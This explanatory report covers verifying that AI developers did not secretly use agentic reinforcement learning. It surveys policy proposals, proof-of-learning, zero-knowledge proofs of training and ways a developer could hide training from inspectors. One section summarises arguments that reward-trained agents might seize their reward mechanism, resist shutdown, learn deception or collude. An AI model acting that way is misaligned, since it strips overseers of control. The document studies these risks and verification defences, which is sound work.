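# Proving a Declared Training Path and Ruling Out Undeclared Reinforcement Learning

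## What would a tool-only agreement forbid, and what would a developer have to prove?

Verification of AI training means checking a developer's claims about how it made an AI model. A government could use it to enforce domestic rules on AI companies, and states could use it to check each other's compliance with a treaty, much as inspectors check nuclear facilities. A tool-only agreement might need such checks. It is a rule or treaty that permits AI systems built as tools and forbids the training of general autonomous agents, which are systems that pursue goals over many steps with little human involvement. The term "tool-only agreement" is a label for a type of rule that several recent proposals approach in different ways.

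A developer under such an agreement would have to show how its models came about, and that requires some knowledge of how training works.

### How developers train a model

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A network consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay on how governments could stop the development of smarter-than-human general AI, describes training as a long series of small adjustments to the weights, each of which improves the network's score on some task. For an image classifier, the score depends on how much probability the network gives to the correct label. The largest models have up to trillions of weights, and training them takes roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to Aguirre's figures from March 2025. During training,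 developers save checkpoints, which are files that each contain a copy of the weights at one moment.

Large language models, which take in and produce text, are usually trained in several stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how text continues, using an enormous fixed collection of writing, largely from the web. In supervised fine-tuning, it then trains on a much smaller collection of prompts and good responses that people have written as demonstrations. In both stages, a target text exists before the training step begins, and the step adjusts the model to make that text more probable.

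*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) points out that good demonstrations are hard to obtain in quantity. Reinforcement learning does not need them. The model produces an output, a person or a program gives it a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

WebShop, a simulated web shop that *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses as an example, can illustrate the procedure. The model receives an instruction and the current page, and outputs a text command such as a search or a click on the "buy now" button. The software environment returns the next page, a reward and a signal that marks whether the task has ended. A recorded attempt is called a rollout. If a developer runs four rollouts on the same shopping instruction, two might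 end with the right purchase and score 1, while the other two fail and score 0. Under REINFORCE, one of the earliest algorithms of this family, the developer subtracts a baseline from each score. If the baseline is the average, 0.5, the successful attempts count as +0.5 and the failures as −0.5. The update then shifts the weights so that the commands in the successful attempts become somewhat more probable and those in the failed attempts somewhat less. No one shows the model the correct sequence of clicks. The result is another checkpoint, in the same format as a checkpoint from any other kind of training.

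### What makes reinforcement learning agentic

Not all reinforcement learning produces agents. Developers have long used a version in which people rate a chatbot's answers and the model learns to give answers that people rate highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a decision problem with a single step: a prompt comes in, the model gives one response, the response receives one score, and the episode ends. Training maximises the expected score,

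J = E[ r(a) ],

where a is the response and r(a) its reward.

In agentic reinforcement learning an episode runs for more than one step. The model sees only part of the state of its environment at any moment. Its output can include actions as well as ordinary text, for example a call to a search tool, which brings in new information, or a command that changes something in the environment. What happens next depends on that action and may also depend on chance. Training maximises the expected sum of rewards over the whole attempt,

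J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The reward may arrive only at the end, for instance when a program passes its tests, or partly along the way as the model makes progress.

Agentic reinforcement learning is training in which a model acts over several steps in an environment and each update makes rewarded courses of action more likely. Because the update depends on the sum of rewards across the steps, a click that earns nothing by itself becomes more probable if it tends to lead to a purchase five pages later.

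Zhang and colleagues also offer a looser definition, based on the autonomous abilities that the training is meant to give a model, such as planning and the use of memory. The formal definition would suit an inspector better, because an inspector can tell from training code whether episodes have more than one step and whether the model's outputs act on an environment. A developer's purpose is much harder to establish from records. A drafter might not expect that, under the formal definition, reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with one answer per problem and an automatic checker would count as single-step training and stay legal. Supervised training on another agent's rollouts is harder to classify.

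### Why proposals for tool-like AI single it out

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed argument. It starts from the premise that a system trained to maximise reward will pursue whatever the reward measures. If the measure leaves out something people care about, training favours behaviour that exploits the gap.

Even a correct measure may not be enough, because the model can learn a different goal that coincided with the intended one during training. Bengio and colleagues cite a video-game agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which normally lay at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

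The last part of the argument concerns much more capable systems. An agent that understood its own training could get more reward by taking control of the mechanism that records the reward, and would then have a reason to stop people from switching it off. The evidence for this is different in kind from the coin result. It consists of a theoretical analysis of optimal behaviour, which real training only approximates, and experiments in which models showed weak forms of such tampering in scenarios that researchers had designed for the purpose. This evidence justifies caution about reward-trained agents, but it does not establish how likely they are to behave this way.

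Bengio and colleagues expect that any plan to escape human control would be complex and slow, which makes skill at long-term planning especially dangerous. Agentic reinforcement learning trains that skill directly.

They trace risky agency to imitation as well as to reinforcement learning. A model that learns from human text may pick up human tendencies towards deception and self-preservation. They also note that a plain language model can serve as an agent if the surrounding software gives it a goal at every turn. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, observes that some agentic systems rely on prompting alone. A ban on agentic reinforcement learning would therefore remove one strong source of autonomy but leave others, so a tool-only agreement would also need rules on deployed systems.

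### Which proposals restrict a method and which restrict a kind of system

Aguirre restricts kinds of system and amounts of computation. He defines Tool AI as "AI that is a controllable tool for human use", and locates the greatest danger where high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence meet. His proposed requirements grow with the number of those properties a system has:

- A system strong in one of them needs no permission before training.
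- A system strong in two needs registration with a national authority.
- A system strong in all three needs prior approval of a safety and security plan.
- Any model above 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ operations per second in use, is prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap.

A system counts as strongly autonomous if it performs, or "can easily be made to perform", many-step tasks without significant human oversight. This test considers what the finished system can do, regardless of how it was trained. Aguirre places AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, among the least problematic systems because it is narrow and very controllable, although its developers trained it partly by reinforcement learning. As a tool for governing computation, he mentions that security features on chips could support "attested training", a cryptographic proof that particular code, data and computation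 went into a model.

Bengio and colleagues propose a design and a research programme, but no prohibition. Their "Scientist AI" would consist of a world model, which generates theories to explain observations, and an inference machine, which gives the probability that an answer is true. They divide agency into three parts, which are the range of actions open to a system, its goal-directedness and its intelligence, and argue that removing any one of these would prevent most loss-of-control risks. The Scientist AI is meant to have no goals of its own and very few possible actions. Its long-term version would avoid reinforcement learning altogether, but only because its designers chose to.

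The inference machine in that design might build on generative flow networks, which developers train to sample outputs in proportion to a reward function. A tool-only agreement that banned all training with a reward could therefore forbid a system designed to lack agency.

The closest thing to a rule on methods is in the draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The agreement, which the United States and China would lead, would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. Within that monitored range, inspectors would check that developers use only approved methods, for example from a whitelist. Scher and colleagues argue that a novel method would be evidence of forbidden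 research. They aim to restrict progress in algorithms, with exceptions for specific applications such as self-driving cars. A tool-only agreement could use the same check if the parties kept agentic reinforcement learning off the list of approved methods.

None of these texts is law. Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) still treated it as a proposed draft in June 2026. The European Union's AI Act does bind developers, but it regulates by kind of system. Aguirre describes it as a law that classifies AI by risk, prohibits unacceptable systems and places duties on high-risk ones. These works do not survey the laws and agreements in force in 2026, so they do not establish whether any existing law or agreement bans agentic reinforcement learning.

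### The objection that reinforcement learning also makes tools

A ban on a training method will also forbid some harmless systems trained with it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that narrow agents, such as those for autonomous driving, might operate safely if their limited abilities make the risk of losing control small enough, though they warn that several narrow agents could collude. Aguirre would leave self-driving cars under existing regulation and exempt them from the stricter liability he wants for general autonomous systems.

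A ban on every form of reinforcement learning would also stop developers from using it for safety. RLHF is the main technique they use to make chatbots behave acceptably, and Aguirre judges that it works surprisingly well, even though users can get around it with modest effort.

So the objection is strong against a blanket ban but weaker against a ban on agentic reinforcement learning in general-purpose models, because the safe examples above are either narrow systems or single-step training. Coding assistants are a harder case because they build on general models and work over many steps, yet developers can reward them for something as bounded as passing a set of tests. Zhang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning turns planning and tool use from fixed routines into robust behaviour, which a user who only wants a dependable tool would also value.

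An agreement could exempt narrow systems or particular uses, but each exemption changes what a developer has to prove. Without exemptions, the inspector needs to know whether any agentic reinforcement learning took place. Exemptions require the inspector to also judge whether each instance stayed within its permitted scope and whether the developer later used the resulting weights for something broader.

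### The Prover and the Verifier

The idea of checking for reinforcement learning predates the current proposals. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes a system for monitoring large training runs through the chips that perform them. His list of properties that an inspector might determine includes "the fraction of steps trained via reinforcement learning", along with the total computation, the content of the training data and the model's performance on tests. He also suggests combined rules, such as a performance limit for any model trained with more than a set amount of reinforcement learning for code generation. A tool-only agreement would be stricter and allow no agentic reinforcement learning.

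Shavit calls the developer the Prover and the party that checks its claims the Verifier. In domestic regulation, the Prover is typically a company and the Verifier is its government. Under a treaty, the Prover may be a state and the Verifier another state or an international body.

He further assumes that the Prover is a "covert adversary", which may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it expects to still look compliant. The Verifier therefore cannot rely on the developer's own report, which a covert adversary will prepare with the inspection in mind. But the Verifier does not have to make violations physically impossible, because a high enough chance of detection will deter this kind of Prover. Treaties leave open defiance to sanctions and other enforcement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the same distinction and concentrates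 on covert violations. It also says that, because the likely violators have large resources, verification and enforcement should make cheating several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than a hundred times as long.

In Shavit's system, the Prover keeps a training transcript, which records the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints of each run. The Verifier can test the transcript by repeating parts of the training. He writes that showing a forbidden run did not happen depends in part on showing which other runs did. The qualification "in part" matters a good deal for a tool-only agreement, because the fraction of reinforcement learning steps is measured within one declared run. That fraction can be zero even if a different run, starting from a copy of the same weights, consists entirely of reinforcement learning.

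The Prover therefore has to support two claims, which need different evidence. The first is that the steps in the declared record lead to these weights. The second is that the developer did no agentic reinforcement learning on these weights or any copy of them, even outside that record.

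## What does a valid proof-of-learning transcript show?

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini et al., 2021) sets out a protocol for testing whether a declared training record leads to a given set of weights. The Verifier re-runs selected segments of the Prover's transcript and compares the results with the saved checkpoints. If they match, the transcript's final weights count as certified weights. The check tests for faithfulness, which means that running the declared steps produces the declared checkpoints.

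Jia and colleagues built the protocol for two commercial problems. The owner of a stolen model might need to prove in an ownership dispute that it trained the model. A company that spreads training across other people's computers might need to confirm that each computer did its share correctly.

### What the Prover saves

Each training step takes a batch, which is a small group of training examples, and changes the weights according to

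Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η ∇L(Wₜ, xₜ),

where Wₜ is the full set of weights after t steps, xₜ is the batch, and L is the model's average error on that batch. The gradient ∇L is the direction of change in the weights that would increase the error fastest, so the step moves the opposite way. The learning rate η sets the size of the move. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch.

Anyone who has the weights, the batch and the settings can repeat the step. The Prover therefore saves:

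- a checkpoint every k steps
- the index numbers of the examples in every batch, in order of use
- a signature of every batch, which is a short code that would come out differently if the examples changed
- the settings at every step, such as the learning rate, the loss function L and the optimiser, which is the exact rule for turning a gradient into an update.

When the dataset is confidential, the Prover can withhold the examples until the Verifier asks for a particular batch, because its signature has already fixed which examples it must produce. After training, the Prover encrypts the transcript with the Verifier's public key and signs it. It can also publish a timestamp to show when the transcript existed.

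Jia and colleagues also require the training algorithm to be on a list of accepted methods or to have its own proof. A developer that openly declared a method outside the list would fail the check, as it would under the whitelist in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

A transcript proves little if its first checkpoint already contains the results of earlier training. When the Prover claims a fresh start, the Verifier tests whether the initial weights in each layer look like random draws from the declared distribution. In the experiments, this test detected training after an average of seven steps in one network and after a single step in another, when both networks still did little better than guessing. If the Prover started from existing weights, it must also supply a transcript for those, and so on back to a random start. Jia and colleagues call this a chain of trust and warn that long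 chains are fragile because the probabilities of passing multiply. If an honest transcript passes 99% of the time, a chain of ten passes only about 90% of the time.

### How the Verifier re-runs a segment

The Verifier first measures how far the weights moved between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints. In every epoch, it checks the Q pairs with the largest movement. Legitimate updates tend to be small, so a large jump is the most likely sign of a false record. In one test, a break between two unrelated stretches of training was far larger than any legitimate update. Checking the same number of steps at random would have had only a 1 in 390 chance of finding it. Jia and colleagues still suggest adding some random checks and periodic tests of the model's performance, because a Prover may know the selection rule.

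For each selected pair, the Verifier obtains the examples, checks their signature, loads the earlier checkpoint and carries out the k steps with the declared settings. The segment passes if

d( Wₜ₊ₖ, g(Wₜ, x) ) ≤ δ.

Here Wₜ₊ₖ is the later checkpoint the Prover saved, and g(Wₜ, x) is the set of weights the Verifier gets by training from Wₜ on the declared batches x. The function d measures the distance between two sets of weights, for example Euclidean distance, and δ is a tolerance. The Verifier needs a tolerance because chips and low-level software introduce small random differences, so even an honest re-run will not produce exactly the same weights.

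To choose δ, Jia and colleagues use a reference distance, d_ref. This is the distance between two models that have the same architecture and dataset but come from separate training runs, with different initial weights and a different order of batches. The normalised error is then

e = maxₜ d( Wₜ₊ₖ, g(Wₜ, x) ) / d_ref.

The maximum is the error of the worst segment. An error near 0 means the Verifier reproduced every segment closely, while an error near 1 means at least one result was about as far from the saved checkpoint as an unrelated model would be. The tolerance must be above the largest error that honest training produces and below d_ref. Jia and colleagues suggest that the law could set both the tolerance and the number of segments to check, and an agreement could do the same.

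An example with invented numbers shows how the comparison works. Take a model with three weights, a reference distance of 0.60 and a tolerance of 0.03:

- The Prover's earlier checkpoint is (0.50, −0.20, 1.10), and its later one is (0.46, −0.17, 1.22).
- The Verifier re-runs the segment and gets (0.461, −0.172, 1.218).
- The differences are 0.001, −0.002 and −0.002, so the Euclidean distance is √0.000009 = 0.003.
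- This is below 0.03, and the segment passes. The normalised error is 0.003 / 0.60 = 0.005.

If the re-run had given (0.42, −0.09, 1.30) instead, the distance would have been 0.12 and the normalised error 0.2. The segment would have failed because the declared batches and settings would not have accounted for the later checkpoint.

### How well re-running worked in the experiments

Jia and colleagues tested the protocol on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100. Each dataset has 50,000 small training images, divided into 10 classes in CIFAR-10 and 100 in CIFAR-100. Each network trained for 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps.

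Repeating the entire ResNet-20 run from the same initial weights and with the same batches gave a normalised error of 0.955, meaning the result was almost as far from the original model as an independently trained one. Re-running single steps from saved checkpoints gave an error of about 0.001. Small random differences accumulate over a long run, so the protocol compares short segments. Software settings that force more predictable arithmetic reduced the full-run error to 0.569, but they slowed training, lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, and did not help with ResNet-50. Saving one checkpoint per epoch, which is common practice, kept the error well below the full-run figure.

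The choice of k also determines how many steps the Verifier re-runs, which is E × Q × k, where E is the number of epochs. With one checkpoint per epoch, k is 390, and checking one segment per epoch means repeating all the training. With a checkpoint every 39 steps, checking one segment per epoch takes a tenth of the computation, but the Prover has to store 2,000 checkpoints instead of 200. The Verifier would also see nearly all the training data by the end, because a different tenth could come up in each of the 200 epochs.

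These results show that honest training of small image classifiers is reproducible enough to check, but they do not provide a tolerance for language models. Jia and colleagues note that δ depends on the hardware, architecture, dataset and settings, so a Verifier would have to calibrate it for each type of run.

### A security goal about the cost of forgery

The protocol's security goal compares two costs. If C_T is the cost of honest training and C_A is the cost of producing a false transcript that passes, the goal is

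E[C_T] ≤ E[C_A],

where E[ ] now stands for an average. Nobody should be able to forge a transcript for less than the training costs. Jia and colleagues assume that the forger has the final weights, the architecture and the dataset, but lacks the random choices behind the original run. They examined several forgery strategies and found none that was both cheaper and able to pass, though part of the argument rests on a conjecture that they could not prove.

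Jia and colleagues count a false proof as "dishonest" only when it takes less computation than the training. This definition suits disputes with thieves and lazy contractors, who want credit for work they did not do. A developer under a tool-only agreement did do the training, so it holds every random seed, batch and checkpoint, and it may be willing to use extra computation to misdescribe what it did. Suppose the training took 100 units of computation. A thief who can forge the transcript with 60 defeats the protocol, but a developer who uses 250 to produce a misleading one falls outside the definition of an attack.

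The cost argument therefore gives an inspector no assurance against such a developer. That assurance would require uniqueness, meaning that no other feasible training history would fit the same weights and pass the same checks.

### Why a proven path does not rule out other training

Even a transcript that is truthful in every detail supports a narrower claim than the agreement needs. A valid proof supports an existential claim:

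∃ s: s is a declared sequence of steps, and s leads to W.

The agreement requires a universal claim:

∀ r: if the developer carried out training run r, on any weights, then r was not agentic reinforcement learning.

The existential claim is true if at least one suitable sequence of steps exists. The universal claim covers everything the developer did, so a single forbidden run makes it false.

Suppose a developer trains a model for 78,000 supervised steps, reaches weights W and files an accurate transcript on Monday. On Tuesday, it copies W to other machines and runs 500 steps of agentic reinforcement learning on simulated shopping tasks, which produces new weights W′. The existential claim is true because the declared steps still lead to W, but the Tuesday run makes the universal claim false. The existential claim therefore does not entail the universal one.

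The chain of trust does not help here because it covers the models that came before W, and the forbidden training on Tuesday started from W. The Verifier could re-run all 78,000 steps without finding a discrepancy, since nothing in the Monday transcript is false.

Two further premises would bridge the gap:

- None of the declared steps was agentic reinforcement learning.
- The developer declared every training run that it carried out.

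An inspector can investigate the first premise by reading the code, settings and data in the transcript. The second premise is completeness, which means that the Prover declared everything it had to. Re-running declared segments provides no evidence of completeness.

### How zero-knowledge proofs replace re-running

Sampled re-running leaves some segments unchecked and exposes confidential data and weights to the Verifier. A zero-knowledge proof of training avoids both problems. A zero-knowledge proof lets a Prover convince a Verifier that it knows secret information that satisfies a public statement, without revealing the information. For training, the secret information includes the data and the weights.

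The Prover first publishes a commitment to each of these, which is a short code that fixes the content without disclosing it. In *zkDL* (2023), an early system for neural networks, the Prover commits to the training examples, their labels and the initial weights. The proof then shows that running the public training algorithm on the committed data gives the committed model.

*ZKBoost* (2026), which applies the method to a family of decision-tree models, sets three requirements for a secure proof. An honest Prover must be able to produce a valid proof, any Prover that produces one must "know" a dataset from which the algorithm yields the model, and the proof must reveal nothing beyond the commitments. Cryptographers call the first requirement "completeness", but the term does not refer to whether a developer declared all its training.

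The definition is again existential. It requires a dataset that leads to the model but places no condition on what else the Prover knows or has trained.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, show how such a proof works for a language model. Their system covers low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains an adapter, which consists of small additional matrices. In every step, the Prover has to prove three computations:

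1. The forward pass, in which the model predicts the text in a training example.
2. The backward pass, which calculates the gradient from the prediction error.
3. The update, which changes the adapter.

Most of this work is matrix multiplication. To check that a matrix C is the product of A and B, the protocol translates the three matrices into polynomials and tests the equation at random points. Two different polynomials agree at very few points, and the protocol draws from about 2²⁵⁴ possible values, so a wrong product has a negligible chance of passing. For operations that do not reduce to addition and multiplication, the Prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table. The Verifier does not repeat the training or see the weights or the examples.

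### Model sizes and costs in recent systems

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single use of a model, because it takes a long time, involves randomness, and each step depends on the one before. Garg and colleagues formalised proofs of training in 2023 and tested them on logistic regression, a simple statistical model. The 2024 system Kaizen proves full training steps for neural networks and combines the proofs of many steps.

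Reported proving times for small networks vary widely. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) puts *zkDL* at under a second per step for a network with 10 million weights. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) gives tens of seconds for the forward and backward computation at the same size. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen takes 882 seconds per step for a network of similar size. At that rate, a run of 78,000 steps, as in the ResNet experiments, would take more than two years to prove if the Prover handled one step at a time.

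The systems for language models save effort by proving less. Liao and colleagues prove only changes to an adapter, as do Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*. Liang and colleagues prove no training steps.

| System | Largest model | What one proof covers | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen, as Liang and colleagues report it | 10.1 million weights | One training step on all weights | 882 s, plus 218 s for commitments |
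| Liao and colleagues | 13 billion weights | One adapter step on one example | 249 s, plus 554 s for commitments |
| Akgül and colleagues | No base model named | One adapter step with texts of 2,048 tokens | 16.8 s or 31.2 s, depending on adapter size |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion weights | One evaluation on 512 tokens | 131 s, plus roughly half an hour to commit to the weights |

(Tokens are the word fragments that language models process.)

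Checking a proof takes between a fraction of a second and about four seconds in all four cases. The obstacle is the time needed to produce the proofs. At 13 billion weights, the system of Liao and colleagues needs about 13 minutes for a step on a single example, so 1,000 such steps would take more than nine days on the one chip they used. Akgül and colleagues report faster steps of 16.8 seconds each, so 10,000 in sequence would take about 47 hours. Their description of the experiments does not name the base model or its size, which makes the timings hard to compare. Their proof also requires simplified arithmetic, which made the fine-tuned models 2 to 3% worse on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text.

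None of these systems proves the full training of a large language model. Proofs that cover every weight have reached models with about ten million weights, far fewer than the largest models have.

### What each of these proofs certifies

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning* describes the transcript closest to what an inspector would want. The Prover publishes a code that identifies the starting model, a commitment to the dataset, and a description of the training program, including the loss function, the optimiser and the rule for selecting batches. A notary can record the code, commitment and description before training begins, so the developer cannot change them afterwards.

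According to Akgül and colleagues, a valid transcript certifies that there exist batches from the committed dataset, chosen by the declared selection rule, and internal optimiser values for which the declared updates lead from the starting model to the released one. The proofs of consecutive steps are linked, so a developer cannot skip a declared step or change a setting partway through. A Verifier could also see from the public description that the loss measures errors in predicting a given text and that the program contains no reward. This would help establish that none of the declared steps was agentic reinforcement learning.

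The proof identifies the base model but does not show how it was trained. A supervised adapter could therefore have a valid proof even if its base model had already gone through agentic reinforcement learning. The Verifier would need separate evidence about the base model, as in the chain of trust, and no zero-knowledge system can currently provide that evidence for a large model.

The name zkLLMPoT stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models, but the system certifies something else. The auditor chooses a test measure, the developer commits to its weights, and only then does the auditor choose the test texts. The developer proves the equation

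v = L( f_θ(S) ),

where θ stands for the committed weights, f_θ(S) is the model's output on the test texts S, L is the measure, and v is the resulting score. Liang and colleagues deliberately leave out the backward pass and the optimiser, which makes the cost independent of the length of training. They also warn that the certificate is no general guarantee of a model's safety or provenance. A model that went through agentic reinforcement learning and one that did not could both obtain the same score on the same texts, and both certificates would be correct.

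The timings are sums of separate measurements of the main operations, run on synthetic numbers with the dimensions of real models, so they do not measure a complete proof for an actual model.

*VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof system for one part of reinforcement learning. It proves that a score came from a particular committed reward model, which is a model that rates another model's answers. Each proof took between 50 and 206 seconds for reward models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The proof does not cover any update that a developer makes with the score, and a record of proven scores would not include scores from a reward model that the developer did not disclose.

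Zero-knowledge proofs also hide the training examples from the inspector, whereas a Verifier who re-runs segments sees the examples in them and may notice that they look like an agent's rollouts. ZkAudit, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes, partly solves this problem. After the developer has committed to its dataset and weights, an auditor can request the result of any function of them, with a proof that the result is correct. For instance, an inspector might ask how many training examples contain tool calls, though the answer would cover only the committed dataset.

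### Why a perfect proof would not reveal undeclared training

Suppose there were no technical limits, and a developer could prove every step of the largest training run with no overhead and no chance of error. The Verifier would receive the code for the starting model, the description of the program, the commitment to the data, the code for the final model and the proof.

Suppose one developer stops training at this point, while another copies the final weights and starts agentic reinforcement learning on the copy. The extra run has its own data, program and final weights, none of which enter the calculation that the Verifier checks, so both developers submit the same files. Any rule for accepting or rejecting those files must therefore give the same result for both, although only the first developer has complied with the agreement. The Verifier needs information from outside the proof to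 tell them apart.

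## Can a transcript pass the checks and still leave out reinforcement learning?

A developer can hide training on a separate copy of the weights, but it can also leave training out of the record of the certified weights themselves. Undeclared reinforcement learning can be missing from that record in three places:

- **Before the declared start.** The first checkpoint already contains the results of earlier training.
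- **Between declared checkpoints.** The developer carried out extra steps that are not in the transcript.
- **In place of the declared data.** The transcript describes supervised training on certain texts, but the developer used something else for some of those steps.

The original proof-of-learning protocol, by Jia and colleagues, checks for all of these with a randomness test on the first checkpoint, a search for unusually large weight changes, and re-running. *SciCheck* (2026), which describes a system for checking scientists' training runs, reports that later researchers constructed false logs that pass these checks and take less compute to produce than honest training. The protocol therefore missed its own security goal, and researchers began to look for stricter protocols.

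### What the stricter goals require

In Shavit's version, called proof-of-training-transcript, the Verifier should accept only the original history of the weights or one very close to it. A transcript counts as false if its data or settings differ from the original by more than a set amount. A protocol is J-efficient if checking a transcript takes at most J units of computing time, and F-hard if no method that takes less than F units can reliably produce a false transcript that passes.

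This goal covers the developer that proof-of-learning left out, one that knows the true transcript and may use more resources than the original run did. F must therefore be far above what honest training requires, ideally high enough to make deception impractical.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a related goal called proof-of-training-data. The Verifier must accept an honest Prover's transcript with probability at least 1 − δ₁. If the Prover declares a dataset D that differs from the true dataset D*, the Verifier must reject the transcript with probability at least 1 − δ₂. This second condition must hold against every computationally feasible method a Prover could use, however much compute it takes relative to the training.

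A protocol needs both faithfulness and uniqueness to meet this goal. Faithfulness alone is not enough because a developer could declare that its finished weights were the random starting point and that no training took place. Re-running zero steps would reproduce the final checkpoint perfectly, yet the transcript would omit the entire training history. The Verifier therefore has to restrict which histories are acceptable and check that the declared one complies.

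Shavit's goal covers the settings of a run as well as the data, whereas the definition by Choi and colleagues covers only the data. This matters for a tool-only agreement because one of the settings is the loss function, which determines whether a step imitates a text or makes it more or less likely according to a reward. A developer could declare the texts correctly but misstate the loss function. Re-running any segment that the Verifier selects would expose this, because the two loss functions would usually change the weights differently.

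Neither work offers a provably secure protocol. Choi and colleagues describe theirs as a set of heuristic tests. Shavit sees one advantage for the Verifier in that the Prover must commit to its transcript without knowing which tests will follow. Inspectors could keep some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. Two years later, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still listed tests for code and data designed to evade partial re-running as an open research problem.

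### Training before the declared start

Jia and colleagues tested whether the initial weights look like random draws. Choi and colleagues consider such statistical tests too loose, because a dishonest Prover can choose among the many starting points that pass. They replace the test with a certified random start, which leaves the Prover almost no choice of initial weights.

The method uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. If a single bit of the file changes, the new code bears no visible relation to the old one. The Prover hashes every example in its dataset, joins the codes together, adds a 32-bit number that it may choose freely, and hashes the result:

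s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand ).

Here d₁ to dₐ are the examples, H is the hash function, ∘ means concatenation, and s_rand is the Prover's number, which lets the Prover run several experiments on the same data. The result s is the random seed. One public generator turns s into the initial weights, and a second turns it into the order in which the run must use the examples.

The Verifier repeats the calculation and checks that the declared initial weights match the generator's output. Weights that already contain the results of reinforcement learning would fail this check, because the Prover could not realistically find a seed that generates them.

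A dishonest Prover might instead look for a certified start from which honest training on harmless data happens to end at the weights it wants to explain. Choi and colleagues argue that this search is hopeless for ordinary neural networks because a network's hidden units, the intermediate values in each layer, have no fixed order. Swapping two units along with all their connections gives a different list of weights that computes the same function. A layer with 10 hidden units has 10! = 3,628,800 such arrangements, and real layers have far more units. A random start is equally likely to lead to any of the arrangements, so the chance that it ends near one particular list of weights is tiny.

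The paper presents this as an informal argument. The argument requires the rearranged versions to lie far apart, which the paper does not prove, and it fails for simple linear models, where training ends in about the same place wherever it starts.

If the argument holds, a certified start closes the gap for models that a developer trains from scratch. Fine-tuning begins from existing weights, so it cannot have a random start. Shavit points out that a developer could split one long run into several short ones and declare that each began where the last ended. He would require every run to start from a known random generator. A fine-tuned model would then need a record that goes back through pre-training, as in the chain of trust.

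### Training in place of the declared data

The order of the examples helps the Verifier detect a false dataset. Suppose a developer trained on D*, which included rollouts, and later declares a dataset D without them. D has a different hash and therefore a different seed, so the order the rules prescribe for D is unrelated to the order the developer used.

The Prover also cannot easily compose examples to fit the checkpoints. It would need to know the weights when training reaches each example, but these depend on the order of the data, which changes whenever the Prover edits an example. Choi and colleagues conclude that D* is the only dataset anyone could feasibly find that leads to those checkpoints when used honestly. They note one gap in this reasoning. Someone might find a way to create examples that push the weights in a chosen direction regardless of their current values, though Choi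 and colleagues knew of no such method in 2023.

All this requires the Verifier to read the order of training from the checkpoints. Choi and colleagues found that it can, because a language model briefly remembers the texts it has just seen. They measure the effect as

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out texts) − (loss on text d),

where the loss is the model's prediction error with weights W, and the held-out texts are ones that the run never used. To give an example with invented numbers, the average loss on held-out texts might be 3.20 both before and after a segment. If the loss on a text from that segment falls from 3.20 to 3.12, its memorisation rises from 0 to 0.08. Texts from other segments should show no such jump.

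The effect is small for a single text, so the test uses many. The Verifier draws texts from the segment and counts how many have a jump above the median for the whole dataset. If the declared order were false, about half of them would. With 100 texts, a count of 65 or more would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time, so it would be strong evidence for the declared order.

A second test estimates how much of the declared data the developer left out of training. The Verifier finds the range that contains the lowest tenth of jumps among held-out texts, then measures what share of the declared texts falls in that range. Texts that the developer skipped behave like held-out texts, so about 10% of them should fall there. If 4% of all the declared texts do, the developer skipped at most 4 ÷ 10 = 40% of the segment. The true figure may be lower, because some texts from honest training also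 show small jumps. A high value therefore doesn't prove deception, but it can help the Verifier choose which segments to re-run.

Choi and colleagues tried the tests on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. They trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, whose developers had published the exact order of the training data. In GPT-2, the test for missing data distinguished complete segments from segments with 5%, 50% or 95% of the texts removed, although the Verifier checked only 1% of the data.

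The memorisation effect is clearer in larger models but fades towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low. In the last 18 checkpoints, it was hard to see in the smallest Pythia model but still clear in the largest. An inspector would want good evidence from this late period because developers usually apply reinforcement learning after the other stages.

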